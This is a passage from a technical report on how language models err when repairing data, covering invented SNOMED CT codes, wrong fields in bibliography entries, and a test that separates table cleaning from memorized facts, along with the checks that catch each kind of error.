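| Other fields, recall | 84.8% → 83.3% | 84.3% → 94.9% |

ARMS's recall in the other fields rose by more than 10 points, while the baseline's fell slightly. Much of the change probably comes from one field, the identifier of the parent sample, which failed the check in all 12 assay types. HuBMAP's old rules identified tissue with codes such as ABC123-BL-1-2-3_456, whereas the current template uses codes such as HBM386.ZGKG.235. Nobody can calculate the new code from the old one without a register that links them.

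If the curator left the old codes in the reference, the baseline could match them by copying, while ARMS would be marked wrong for following its rule and leaving the field blank. Sample codes differ from record to record, so they have a large effect on the score when each distinct value counts once. If the old codes were left in, many of the 216 omissions in which the expected value was available would be correct refusals to write an invalid code.

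The exclusion followed a mechanical rule, so it is hard to argue that the researchers were discarding results they disliked. But the rule removed some of the hardest fields. Eight of the 16 excluded ontology fields hold the names of reagent kits, which have long labels and part numbers. The 84.7% recall after the exclusion was therefore measured on an easier set of fields than the 67.4% before it.

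## SNOMED CT codes that do not exist

Hospitals use SNOMED CT, an international ontology of clinical terms, to record diagnoses, procedures and test results as numeric codes. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had three language models read hospital notes and assign a code to each clinical phrase. Although this task labels text rather than repairing a table, it isolates a step in many repairs, writing an identifier from memory. The seed bank's cleaner must do the same when it replaces "M. Weber" with a register number.

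Between 11% and 19% of the codes that the models wrote from memory did not exist. When the models chose from search results instead, they gave almost no nonexistent codes, but their F1 scores fell by half or more.

### The structure of a code

The SNOMED CT code for pneumonia is 233604007. Its digits carry no information about the disease, and SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation* warns that nobody can infer a concept's meaning from its number. A model therefore cannot work out the code from facts about pneumonia. The code must have been in its training data or be in a list it can consult.

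A SNOMED CT code has a structure that a program can check. The table shows the parts of the code for pneumonia and of a longer code, 5281000124103, which SNOMED International's *Namespaces* gives as the code for persistent asthma.

| Part, from left to right | Pneumonia | Persistent asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Item number | 233604 | 528 |
| Namespace (who issued the code) | none | 1000124 |
| Partition (kind of entry) | 00 | 10 |
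| Check digit | 7 | 3 |

Codes that originated in the International Edition have the short form. National bodies and companies can publish extensions with extra concepts, and the codes for those concepts have the long form. The namespace 1000124 belongs to the US National Library of Medicine. According to SNOMED International's *Partition Identifier*, both 00 and 10 mark a concept, while other values mark descriptions or relationships.

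The check digit catches any error in a single digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits, as SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* explains. It also catches most invented codes, because a random last digit has only a one in ten chance of being right.

Language models write a code in tokens, which are short chunks of text. A model that splits numbers into groups of three digits would write the pneumonia code as 233, then 604, then 007. The model picks each chunk because it is likely to follow the preceding text, and nothing restricts it to chunks that complete a listed code. A program that chooses from a closed list can still pick the wrong concept, but it cannot produce a code that isn't on the list. Every short concept code ends in 00 and one more digit, a pattern that is easy to imitate, but to get the last digit right the model must either have memorized the whole code or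 calculate the digit.

### How many codes the models invented

Born and colleagues used 272 discharge summaries, the reports that hospitals write when patients leave, and kept 68 of them for the test. They tried Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in four settings:

- Phrases supplied: the prompt listed the phrases and their positions, and the model wrote a code for each.
- End to end: the model found the phrases, counted their positions in characters and wrote the codes.
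- Phrases quoted: the model found the phrases and wrote the codes, but quoted each phrase instead of counting characters.
- Search: the model quoted the phrases, a program found five candidate codes for each, and the model chose among them.

The table gives the share of codes that were absent from the March 2025 US release, which was current at the time. In each cell, the first figure counts every code the model wrote and the second counts each distinct code once.

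| Setting | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases supplied | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
| End to end | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
| Phrases quoted | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
| Search | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

The two figures differ because real codes recur more often than invented ones. Suppose a model writes ten real codes nine times each and ten invented codes once each. Invented codes make up only 10% of the 100 entries but half of the 20 distinct codes. The paper's headline range of 20% to 55% refers to distinct codes. The share of all entries that are invented is much smaller, about one in nine to one in five.

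Supplying the phrases raised the share of invented codes for all three models by 1 to 3 percentage points compared with letting them quote phrases, a result Born and colleagues call paradoxical. A likely reason is that the prompt required a numeric code for every listed phrase, whereas a model that finds its own phrases can skip those it can't code. Supplying the phrases made little difference to the two Claude models' rates compared with the end-to-end setting. GPT-5.2 had its lowest rates in the end-to-end setting, but it also found fewer than a tenth of the phrases there.

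The phrases that most often led models to invent a code were mostly abbreviations for routine blood measurements, such as MCV, MCH and RDW. Born and colleagues examined the 100 worst phrases for each model in the tests where the researchers supplied the phrases. All 100 had a valid code somewhere in the reference annotations, so gaps in SNOMED CT do not explain the invented codes.

GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. For MCV it wrote 787-2, a correct LOINC code for that measurement, but also 33728-7, the code for the largest dimension of a tumour. Like "Germany" in the seed table, 787-2 is correct but not valid under the specification.

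### Which check catches which error

A format check tests whether a code has a permitted length, partition and check digit, and needs no copy of SNOMED CT. A lookup searches for the code in a particular release. The two catch different errors:

| Error | Format check | Lookup in the current US release |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed code | catches it | catches it |
| Well-formed code that nobody has issued | misses it | catches it |
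| Deprecated code | misses it | catches it only if the program reads the code's status |
| Code from another extension, absent from the US release | misses it | catches it |
| Real, current code for the wrong concept | misses it | misses it |

Nearly all the invented codes were malformed, usually because the check digit was wrong. Without search, 18.7% to 54.5% of distinct codes were malformed, depending on the model. Dividing these figures by each model's share of nonexistent codes shows that 96% to 99% of the distinct nonexistent codes were malformed. The paper's conclusion gives this proportion as roughly one-third, but that figure matches the paper's tables only as a share of all distinct codes.

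If the models had written the last digit at random, only about 90% of the codes they invented would have been malformed. The actual figure may be higher because models remembered real codes with one digit wrong, a mistake that the check digit always catches. It may also be higher because some invented codes that passed the check happened to match real codes for other concepts, and Born and colleagues would have counted those as existing. The second possibility is a reason not to let a program keep asking until a code passes the format check, because some of the codes that passed would be real ones with the wrong meaning.

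Without search, another 3.6% to 4.7% of the models' distinct codes were deprecated. SNOMED International keeps deprecated codes in each release so that old records remain readable, and marks them as inactive, as its *Meaning of the Active Field* describes. A lookup that checks only whether a code exists will therefore accept them. Even with search, about 0.6% of the models' distinct codes were deprecated, which suggests that the search index contained inactive concepts.

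A program can repair many deprecated codes without a language model. According to SNOMED International's *Changes to Components*, editors who retire a duplicate must link it to the one concept with the same meaning. An ambiguous concept may link to several possible replacements, so a program would need the clinical note to choose between them. Some outdated concepts have no replacement, and the only sound options are to leave the old code or send it to a person.

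Codes from other extensions are harder to judge. Without search, each model produced codes from a mix of 2 to 10 extensions, including those of Britain's National Health Service and Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. A code's namespace shows who issued it, not which editions include it, so an unexpected namespace is not necessarily an error. HL7, an organisation that publishes standards for health records, notes that no single distribution contains every SNOMED CT code. Anyone checking a code therefore needs to state which edition they used. In this test, at most 1.3% of a model's distinct codes were well-formed but missing from the US release, regardless of whether another body had issued them.

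Real codes for the wrong concept were much more common. The paper's accuracy figures for the setting with supplied phrases divide each model's output as follows:

| Share of all codes | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 30% | 45% | 39% |
| Exists but differs from the reference | 56% | 41% | 42% |
| Does not exist | 14% | 14% | 19% |

Silent errors would come from the middle row, but that row depends heavily on the reference values, which are open to question. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing program for this task. They re-annotated the notes with that program, had Claude Haiku 4.5 remove the links it judged wrong (13% of them), and combined the rest with the original annotations. In one blood test, the original annotation for "Na" was the code for a blood sodium measurement, and the new one is the code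 for a serum sodium measurement. A model that gives the original answer now scores zero for it. The company's own program, which helped produce the new reference values, reached an F1 of 90%. Born and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair and grey out the result.

The counts of nonexistent codes are much more reliable, because whether a code is in the SNOMED CT release doesn't depend on how anyone annotated the notes. The re-annotation could affect these counts only indirectly, by changing which phrases the models had to code when the prompt supplied the phrases.

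Other studies found different mixtures of errors. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, which tested GPT-5 on codes for brain tumour operations, reports that nonexistent codes and misused real codes were about equally common. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* reports far fewer invented codes in a test where models listed codes for studies of medicines. Of 364 errors, 268 were omissions and only 5 were malformed or nonexistent codes, about 2% of the 209 codes the models wrote. The models left out most of the codes the experts had listed, possibly including ones they would otherwise have invented. Another 62 errors were mostly genuine SNOMED CT and drug codes where the reference used codes from a different system, and a clearer specification might have prevented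 them.

### Why search lowered the scores

Search eliminated invented codes, except for one each from Opus and Sonnet, because the models only had to copy one of five codes from the prompt. The table compares search with the setting in which the models quoted phrases and wrote codes from memory.

| Memory → search | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72% → 16% | 45% → 23% | 55% → 19% |
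| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% → 20% | 55% → 25% | 61% → 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% → 20% | 32% → 25% | 44% → 22% |

Precision fell partly because the models wrote more codes with search. Dividing recall by precision, as in the HuBMAP test, gives about 81 codes per 100 reference codes for Opus from memory and 125 with search. The number rose from 62 to 149 for GPT-5.2 and from 44 to 128 for Sonnet. In the search setting, the models first listed phrases without having to name codes, which seems to have made them list many more phrases. The program then found five candidates for every phrase, including those the reference leaves uncoded.

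But recall fell too, so the models also lost codes that they had previously got right. The search design was probably the cause. The program turned each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with embeddings of SNOMED CT's full official names. It did not use the rest of the note or each concept's synonyms. "Na" looks nothing like "Sodium measurement, serum (procedure)", so the right code could easily have been missing from the five candidates. In that case the model could not give the right answer, even if it could have produced the code without the search.

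The prompt did allow the model to write 000000000 if no candidate fitted, but models seem to use such options rarely. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models that chose primary-care codes from search results. Most invented almost no codes, and 28 reached an F1 above 0.8, but the models rarely answered that no code fitted, and in some examples they picked a code for an unintelligible phrase.

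Many of the wrong choices in Born and colleagues' search setting may have been close to right. Another of their scores measures how well the characters labelled with each concept overlap with the reference, weighting every concept equally. On that score, search did better than memory for all three models, rising from 9% to 15% for Opus. This could happen if search failed mainly on a few very common phrases, such as the blood test abbreviations. When the score included partial credit for concepts with similar meanings, Opus rose from 27% to 45%. But this version favours search because it measures similarity with the same kind of embeddings that selected the candidates.

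A better search can avoid most of this loss. *OntologyAligner* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) tested a similar method on the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary of signs and symptoms. It indexed 44,814 names and synonyms for HPO's 19,836 concepts and showed the model each candidate's synonyms and definition. About 87% of the final choices were correct, but accuracy fell to 58% for phrases that shared no word with any listed name. Three candidates worked about as well as twenty, so a list of five is long enough if the search is good. The task was easier in some respects, because the phrases had already been extracted and HPO is many times smaller than SNOMED CT.

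Another option is to use the model only to identify the concept. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) had a model extract diagnoses and findings from medical exam questions to build artificial patient records. They treated any codes the model proposed as candidates and used fixed matching rules to assign the final codes.

### Common concepts with rarely printed codes

Born and colleagues found almost no relationship between how often a concept occurs and how often the models invented a code for it, although one might expect fewer invented codes for common conditions. They estimated how often each concept occurs by running a commercial program on 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation was −0.04, so frequency accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation.

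Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B the exact name of every term in HPO and in the branch of the Gene Ontology (GO) that describes parts of cells, and asked for its identifier. The models answered correctly for about 9% of the HPO terms and 17% of the GO terms. Hier and colleagues then tested nine possible predictors of success, including the length of the term and its depth in the ontology. The strongest predictors were measures of exposure to the identifier, such as how often it appears in published papers and how often curators have used the term to describe a disease or protein. The models answered correctly for fewer than 1 in 200 of the terms that curators had never used.

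The two studies measured different kinds of frequency. Doctors write "MCV" in note after note, but they don't write its SNOMED CT code beside it. A concept can therefore be common in hospitals while its code hardly ever appears in text that a model could learn from. Hier and colleagues' own figures show how far the two can diverge:

| Average per term | HPO | GO |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in a large public archive that mention the term | 30,903 | 3,962 |
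| Papers that mention its identifier | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Correct identifiers from GPT-4o | 8.8% | 17.8% |

The HPO terms appear in far more papers, but GPT-4o knew the GO identifiers better.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Hier and colleagues counted correct identifiers, while Born and colleagues' correlation concerns nonexistent ones. A real code for the wrong disease would count as a failure in the first study but not in the second. The type of correlation may also matter, since a few extremely common concepts can hide a pattern among the rest.

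Further training on pairs of terms and identifiers may not help much when the identifiers are obscure. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) reports that such training helped the model memorise pairs for GO but brought little benefit for HPO. The paper suggests that identifiers remain arbitrary strings to a model until they have appeared often enough in its original training data.

Newer models can recall some identifiers well. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) gave models the design of 675 cancer trials without their titles or registration numbers. Claude returned the exact eight-digit number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%. Public registries list trial numbers alongside descriptions of the trials, so the models had probably seen many of these pairs. Born and colleagues tested older models, and newer ones may invent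 fewer SNOMED CT codes.

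## Bibliography entries with wrong fields

A bibliography entry records a work's authors, title, year, journal, pages and other details. Publishers deposit the same details in public databases, so anyone can check an entry field by field. This check is needed because a wrong field usually looks as convincing as a right one. Page numbers, for example, have no check digit like the one that exposes most invented SNOMED CT codes. In *CiteAudit* (2026), Shi, Sun and colleagues point out that a slightly altered title can seem plausible both to people and to programs that accept near matches.

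In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three language models with web search to write entries for 931 scientific papers. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries had every field right. When the models revised their entries against official records in a separate step, these figures rose to 91.5% and 78.3%.

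### A citation that changed during formatting

The same errors can appear when someone asks a model to tidy a reference they already have. Dukanovic (2025), a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, described an example to a US court in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. Her firm was defending Anthropic, which makes Claude, in a copyright lawsuit. A colleague had found a statistics article, and Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. The table compares the article with the footnote the firm filed, which the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduced in *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025).

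| | Article at the link | Footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke | Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel |
| Title | Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events | A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data |
| Journal | The American Statistician | The American Statistician |

Claude also reworded two other citations. It changed the title "Computing Necessary Sample Size" to "Sample Size Estimation", and "Windward Environmental LLC" to "Lower Windward Environmental LLC".

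The lawyers checked the citations and corrected the volume and page numbers, but they missed the wrong title and authors. The footnote's link led to a real article that supported the argument, so nothing seemed wrong when they read it.

It is hard to tell how often this happens. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) examined the proceedings of four computing conferences and found 46 citations in 2025 in which most of the listed authors were wrong, compared with none in 2021. Some of the 46 were to papers that do not seem to exist. The timing suggests that language models were responsible, but Bienz and colleagues could not prove it.

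### How the benchmark worked

Rao and Callison-Burch chose papers from artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, in three groups:

- popular papers, the most cited from 2010 to 2022;
- little-cited papers from 2015 to 2025;
- recent papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them published after the models' knowledge ended.

In each prompt, the researchers gave the model a paper's title and first author (both authors if there were two) and asked for its entry in BibTeX, a text format that typesetting programs turn into a reference list. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They scored nine fields: entry type, authors, title, year, venue, volume, issue number, pages and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). A field counted as correct if it matched any citable version of the paper, so a model could cite a preprint without penalty.

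Most of the errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the values they should have given and wrote a wrong or incomplete value in another 6.3%. An average entry had about 8.3 fields that the researchers could score. If errors had fallen at random, the share of perfect entries would have been:

0.836^8.3 ≈ 0.23

The actual share was more than twice as high because errors tended to occur together in the same entries.

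The scoring behind the 50.9% figure was too lenient on authors and too strict on titles. The author field counted as correct if the first author's surname matched, and the prompt had already supplied that name. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname, accuracy for the field fell from 90.7% to 79.6%, most often because a model had shortened the list. The prompt had also supplied the titles, but they scored only 80.6%, mostly because of minor formatting differences.

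### Why recent papers scored worse

Accuracy depended more on which group a paper belonged to than on the model or the subject. The table shows the share of correct fields.

| | Popular | Little-cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.4% | 77.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 86.8% | 83.4% |
| All three | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so a lack of searching does not explain their errors on those papers. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when search is on. They report that a model often finds the right paper and then writes the entry from memory instead of copying the details. That works for a famous paper, whose details appear many times in the training data. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 papers, 48 of them popular, and still got 85.1%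 of the fields right.

This is an inference, because the companies' search tools do not show whether a model copied a value or produced it from memory. Search results also seem poorer for new papers. GPT-5's knowledge ends in October 2024, before any of the recent papers came out, so a lack of memory can't explain why its accuracy on artificial intelligence papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the drop to search engines not having indexed the newest papers. The 27.7-point gap between popular and recent papers therefore probably reflects both a lack of memory and weaker search results.

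Consulting more sources did not solve the problem. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 per entry and Gemini only 8, but Gemini's accuracy was less than 10 points lower on recent papers than on popular ones. Across the three models, page numbers had the largest drop, from 93.2% correct on popular papers to 41.4% on recent ones. Author accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 79.8%, probably because search results display authors' names prominently.

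### The wrong paper or the wrong page

Rao and Callison-Burch identify two patterns of error. In whole-entry substitution, the model describes a different paper. They give an example from GPT-5:

| Field | Requested paper | GPT-5's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Impact of relapse site on oncological outcomes after radical nephroureterectomy | Clinical implications of intravesical recurrence after radical nephroureterectomy |
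| Journal | Journal of Clinical Oncology | International Journal of Urology |
| Volume and number | 34, 2_suppl | 23, 5 |
| Pages | 426 | 378–384 |

Both papers are real, have the same first author and year, and are about the same disease. Comparing the entry's title with the requested one would catch the mistake, but checking that the DOI exists would not, because the DOI in GPT-5's entry belongs to the second paper.

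In the other pattern, only one field is wrong. Gemini gave the correct authors, title, year and venue for "Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks", a well-known paper from 2012. But it gave the pages as 539–547, while the reference entry has 548–556. Both ranges are nine pages long. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the model had memorized the paper's length but not its position in the volume. Gemini could also have taken the range from a source that numbers the pages differently.

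Isolated errors were far more common than whole-entry substitutions. Of the 1,372 entries with any error, 895 had only one or two faulty fields. Whole-entry substitution, which required at least three values that clearly came from another paper, occurred in 14. The other 463 had three or more faulty fields but did not meet that definition.

The count of 14 is probably too low. A second language model classified the wrong values one field at a time, and a lone "23" is hard to recognise as another paper's volume number. In GPT-5's entry above, the second model labelled the volume, number and pages as invented, although they fit the urology paper. Some of the 463 mixed entries may therefore be substitutions too.

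*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) offers a possible explanation for isolated errors in references that models write from memory. The paper trained probes, small programs that try to detect an error from a model's internal activity. A probe trained on one field did little better than chance on the others, which suggests a model represents errors in different fields separately.

### Separating lookup from revision

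Rao and Callison-Burch built a program called clibib to repair the entries. It takes a DOI, web address or title and fetches the matching record from bibliographic databases. No language model writes any part of that record. The researchers tested two ways of using clibib.

In the combined version, the model had both web search and clibib. It had to find the paper's DOI or web address, pass it to clibib, interpret the result and write the entry. In the separate version, the researchers started with the entry the model had already written. A program fetched the official record, and the model, now without tools, received both. Its instructions were to use the database's value for every field the database had if the titles matched, and otherwise to leave its own entry unchanged.

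| | Correct fields: no clibib | Combined | Separate | Correct fields spoiled: combined | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% | not tested | 1.0% |

The last two columns give the regression rate:

regression rate = fields that were correct before and wrong afterwards / fields that were correct before

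The combined version spoiled 592 correct fields out of 12,458, or 4.8%, compared with 0.8% for the separate version. The 0.8% includes Gemini, which could not run the combined version, but GPT-5 and Claude also each spoiled a smaller share with the separate version. The combined version corrected 1,277 errors, so it spoiled nearly one correct field for every two errors it fixed. Judging by its percentages, the separate version spoiled about one for every 13.

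Rao and Callison-Burch argue that separating search from revision helps because comparing two entries is simpler than searching and revising at once. The prompt for the separate version also gave priority to the database's value whenever the titles matched.

Two other differences between the versions may have contributed. The combined version rewrote every entry from scratch, so a correct field could change just because the model answered differently the second time. The separate version gave the model its earlier answer to keep. Its program also looked up each paper using the web address or DOI in the benchmark's data, while the model in the combined version had to find them itself. Someone who knows only a title would not have the address or DOI, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit of separation alone.

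The separate version was also poorly suited to whole-entry substitutions because the second prompt contained the two entries but not the original request. If the model had described the wrong paper, the correct record would have a different title, and a model following the instructions would keep its mistake. Only 2 of the 14 substitutions became fully correct, compared with 57.9% of the entries with isolated errors.

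A simple test could have caught some of these cases. Before passing on a record, the program checked its title using this measure:

overlap = words in both titles / different words in either title

The test ignored common words and rejected any score below 0.3. The two nephroureterectomy titles share 2 of their 11 distinct words, a score of 0.18. Applying the same test to the requested title and the model's entry would have revealed GPT-5's substitution.

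The benchmark's reference values came partly from the same service that clibib uses, which could have inflated the gains. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore looked separately at the three subjects for which they had also consulted other databases. Accuracy there rose by 9.8 points, compared with 8.0 overall and 2.8 in materials science, which had no second database. They would expect the opposite pattern if the shared source explained the gains. The comparison is not conclusive, however, because many papers in those three subjects had no match in the second database either.

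Official records can be wrong as well. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) examined 828 references in computing education papers whose listed authors seemed not to match the publisher's data. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's stored copy was wrong.

### Copying the record without the model

Even in the separate version, a model wrote the final entry. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) tested having a program copy the record instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received 104 vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and worked with web search alone or with DBLP, a database of computer science publications. With DBLP, the model either wrote the entry from the search results or only chose the paper, and a program then saved the record directly to a file.

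| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes | DBLP, program copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect entry | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Missing details | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong values | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search alone, Claude changed the correct author name "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". Szeider describes such errors as the model "correcting" unfamiliar names to common variants.

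Access to DBLP eliminated wrong values, but the model still left out many DOIs, volumes and page numbers when it wrote the entries itself. Copying the entries from DBLP eliminated those omissions too. The reference values also came from DBLP, so a copied entry necessarily matched them if the model had chosen the right paper. Copying did not help the model choose, and about one entry in six still described the wrong paper.

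### Leaving doubtful replacements to a person

The program *citecheck* (Lee, 2026) abstains when the match between a reference and a database record is uncertain. It reads a manuscript's reference list, searches up to four databases and compares each entry's title, authors, venue, year and identifiers with the records it finds. If the evidence is weak, it searches again with a different query, up to three times in all.

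The program keeps this analysis separate from any change to the manuscript. It first previews the proposed edits and blocks replacements that it classes as unsafe. It leaves ambiguous entries unchanged and lists them for a person to review. The program may therefore show the author a match that isn't reliable enough to write into the file.

Doubt often arises when a paper exists both as a preprint and as a journal article. Lee has *citecheck* rank linked versions with the journal first, then the conference, then the preprint. But if the versions conflict and the evidence does not support a safe replacement, the program flags the entry instead of rewriting it. If the citing author relied on a passage that appears only in the preprint, replacing the citation would produce a valid entry for a version that the author did not use.

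The software passes 47 automated tests, including tests of blocked replacements and version conflicts. Lee has not yet run it on a large set of references, so it is unclear how often it blocks correct repairs or allows wrong ones.

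## Hospitals and films under invented names

Language models wrote better bibliography entries for famous papers than for new ones, probably in part because they had memorized the famous ones. Memorization can also help when a model cleans a table of well-known hospitals or films, so a high score on such a table is a poor guide to how the model would handle a company's private records. To measure this effect, Yang and colleagues built a test called CoRe (Cleaning or Recalling), which gives a model the same damaged table once with real names and once with invented ones.

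DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese commercial model, repaired tables much less accurately when invented names replaced the real ones. On a table of hospitals, its repair F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.16 in the columns that identify a hospital. Its detection F1 fell less, from 1.0 to 0.73. The model still noticed more than half of the damaged cells, but it usually wrote the wrong value in them. On a table of films, its accuracy on release years fell from 91% to 18%, although the cells listed the same candidate years in both versions.

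### Four versions of each table

CoRe starts from public tables that researchers often use to test cleaning programs. Each comes as a damaged copy and a reference copy. Yang and colleagues compared four versions:

- **Original:** 1,000 rows from the public table, with real names.
- **Fresh:** real records from outside the public table, with the same kinds of errors.
- **Words:** the original rows under invented names made of English words.
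- **Syllables:** the original rows under meaningless names, such as "Drikel Jouiou" for a film.

The two invented versions keep every error in its original position and leave the other columns unchanged. Generic terms such as "hospital" and "street" stay, while phone numbers and other identifying numbers become random digits. The main scores cover the identity columns, which name or locate an entity. For a hospital, these are the provider number, name, address, city, ZIP code, county and phone number.

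Each pair of versions isolates something different, though never perfectly:

| Versions compared | What the comparison measures | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original and words | The effect of replacing known names with unknown ones | Links between facts disappear too, such as the one between a ZIP code and a state |
| Words and syllables | How much familiar spelling helps | Syllable names reuse a small set of parts, which can be a clue |
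| Original and syllables | The two effects together | Both of the above |
| Fresh and words | How other real records compare with invented names | The records differ, so one set may be harder |
| Original and fresh | Whether a model does better on the public table than on other real records | The records differ, so a gap does not prove memorization |

The fresh hospital table is a weak test of unfamiliar data because 33 of its 34 hospitals also appear in the original, so only the invented names test this properly.

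In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) used a similar pairing for questions about football databases. Strong models usually read an altered fact correctly from a single cell, but they answered from real-world facts more often when they had to combine tables.

In CoRe's main test, the prompt included instructions to make corrections and leave correct cells alone, but not the conventions that the reference values follow. Each prompt had 20 rows about different hospitals or films, so the model could not copy a value from another row about the same one. The test used four commercial models, with reasoning off or at low effort, and four smaller models that anyone can download. It did not include Claude or Gemini.

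### Seeing the damage without undoing it

Nearly all the errors in the hospital table replace a character with "x", usually everywhere it occurs in the cell. This would turn "Sheffield" into "Shxffixld", which anyone who knows the town can correct. If the same kind of error turns the invented name "Drikel" into "Drxkel", the x is just as easy to spot, but the original could also have been "Drakel" or "Drokel".

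The table shows repair F1 on the 219 errors in the identity columns.

| | Original | Fresh | Words | Syllables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

In the remaining columns, DeepSeek scored between 0.91 and 0.95 on all four versions, so the invented names did not make it worse at cleaning in general. Yang and colleagues built the invented versions three times, and the gap between original and syllable names varied by at most 0.06 for any model, so the drop did not depend on one particular set of names.

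The two F1 scores make it possible to estimate how many wrong values a model wrote. With E errors, P changed cells and R repairs, as before, let D be the number of damaged cells that the model changed to anything at all. Then:

repair F1 = 2R / (P + E)

detection F1 = 2D / (P + E)

D = R × detection F1 / repair F1

DeepSeek repaired 28 cells under syllable names, so it changed about 28 × 0.73 / 0.16 ≈ 128 damaged cells. The same calculation for the other versions gives these approximate counts:

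| DeepSeek, 219 damaged cells | Repaired | Given another wrong value | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 193 | 26 | 0 |
| Words | 104 | 94 | 21 |
| Syllables | 28 | 100 | 91 |

The middle column contains the hallucinated corrections. A person can see that "Drxkel" is damaged, but "Drakel" looks like any other name in the table, so the repair makes the error hard to notice. DeepSeek abstained more as the names became stranger, but not nearly enough to avoid this. GPT-6.1-Sol was far more careful, changing only 105 cells under syllable names and getting 100 of them right.

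Many of these cells could be repaired only by guessing. In the syllable version, 97 of the 219 errors were in numbers, and nobody can work out the missing digit of a random phone number from a single row. The commercial models repaired between 5 and 11 of them, about as many as picking digits at random would. The best response would have been to flag the cell, but the prompt asked only for a row, a column and a new value, so a model that detected an error it could not fix had to guess or leave the error out.

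Using a larger model did not help with the syllable names, which contain no familiar words. Across Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, repair F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.44 to 0.55 on the original public table and from 0.07 to 0.19 to 0.31 with word names, but was 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03 with syllable names. A comparison on the public table alone would not show that the largest model's advantage disappears with syllable names.

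### How GPT-6.1-Sol restored invented names

GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.62 largely because of a regularity in the test. Yang and colleagues built all the syllable names for the hospital table from 24 syllables, and every prompt contained all 24. If "dri" is the only syllable that starts with "dr", a reader who has never seen the name can still correct a damaged "drx" to "dri".

This reasoning gives a unique answer for 95 of the damaged names. GPT-6.1-Sol restored 74 of them, the other commercial models restored 8 to 12, and the downloadable models at most one. Nobody had told the models about the 24 syllables, so GPT-6.1-Sol must have picked up the pattern from the undamaged names around each error, which the other models also had.

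Reasoning effort does not fully explain the difference. DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-Max ran without reasoning, but GLM-5.3 ran at the same low effort as GPT-6.1-Sol and restored only 10. More effort might have helped all of them. Names in real tables rarely come from such a small set of syllables, so 0.62 probably overestimates how well GPT-6.1-Sol would repair unfamiliar names elsewhere.

### Film numbers and release years

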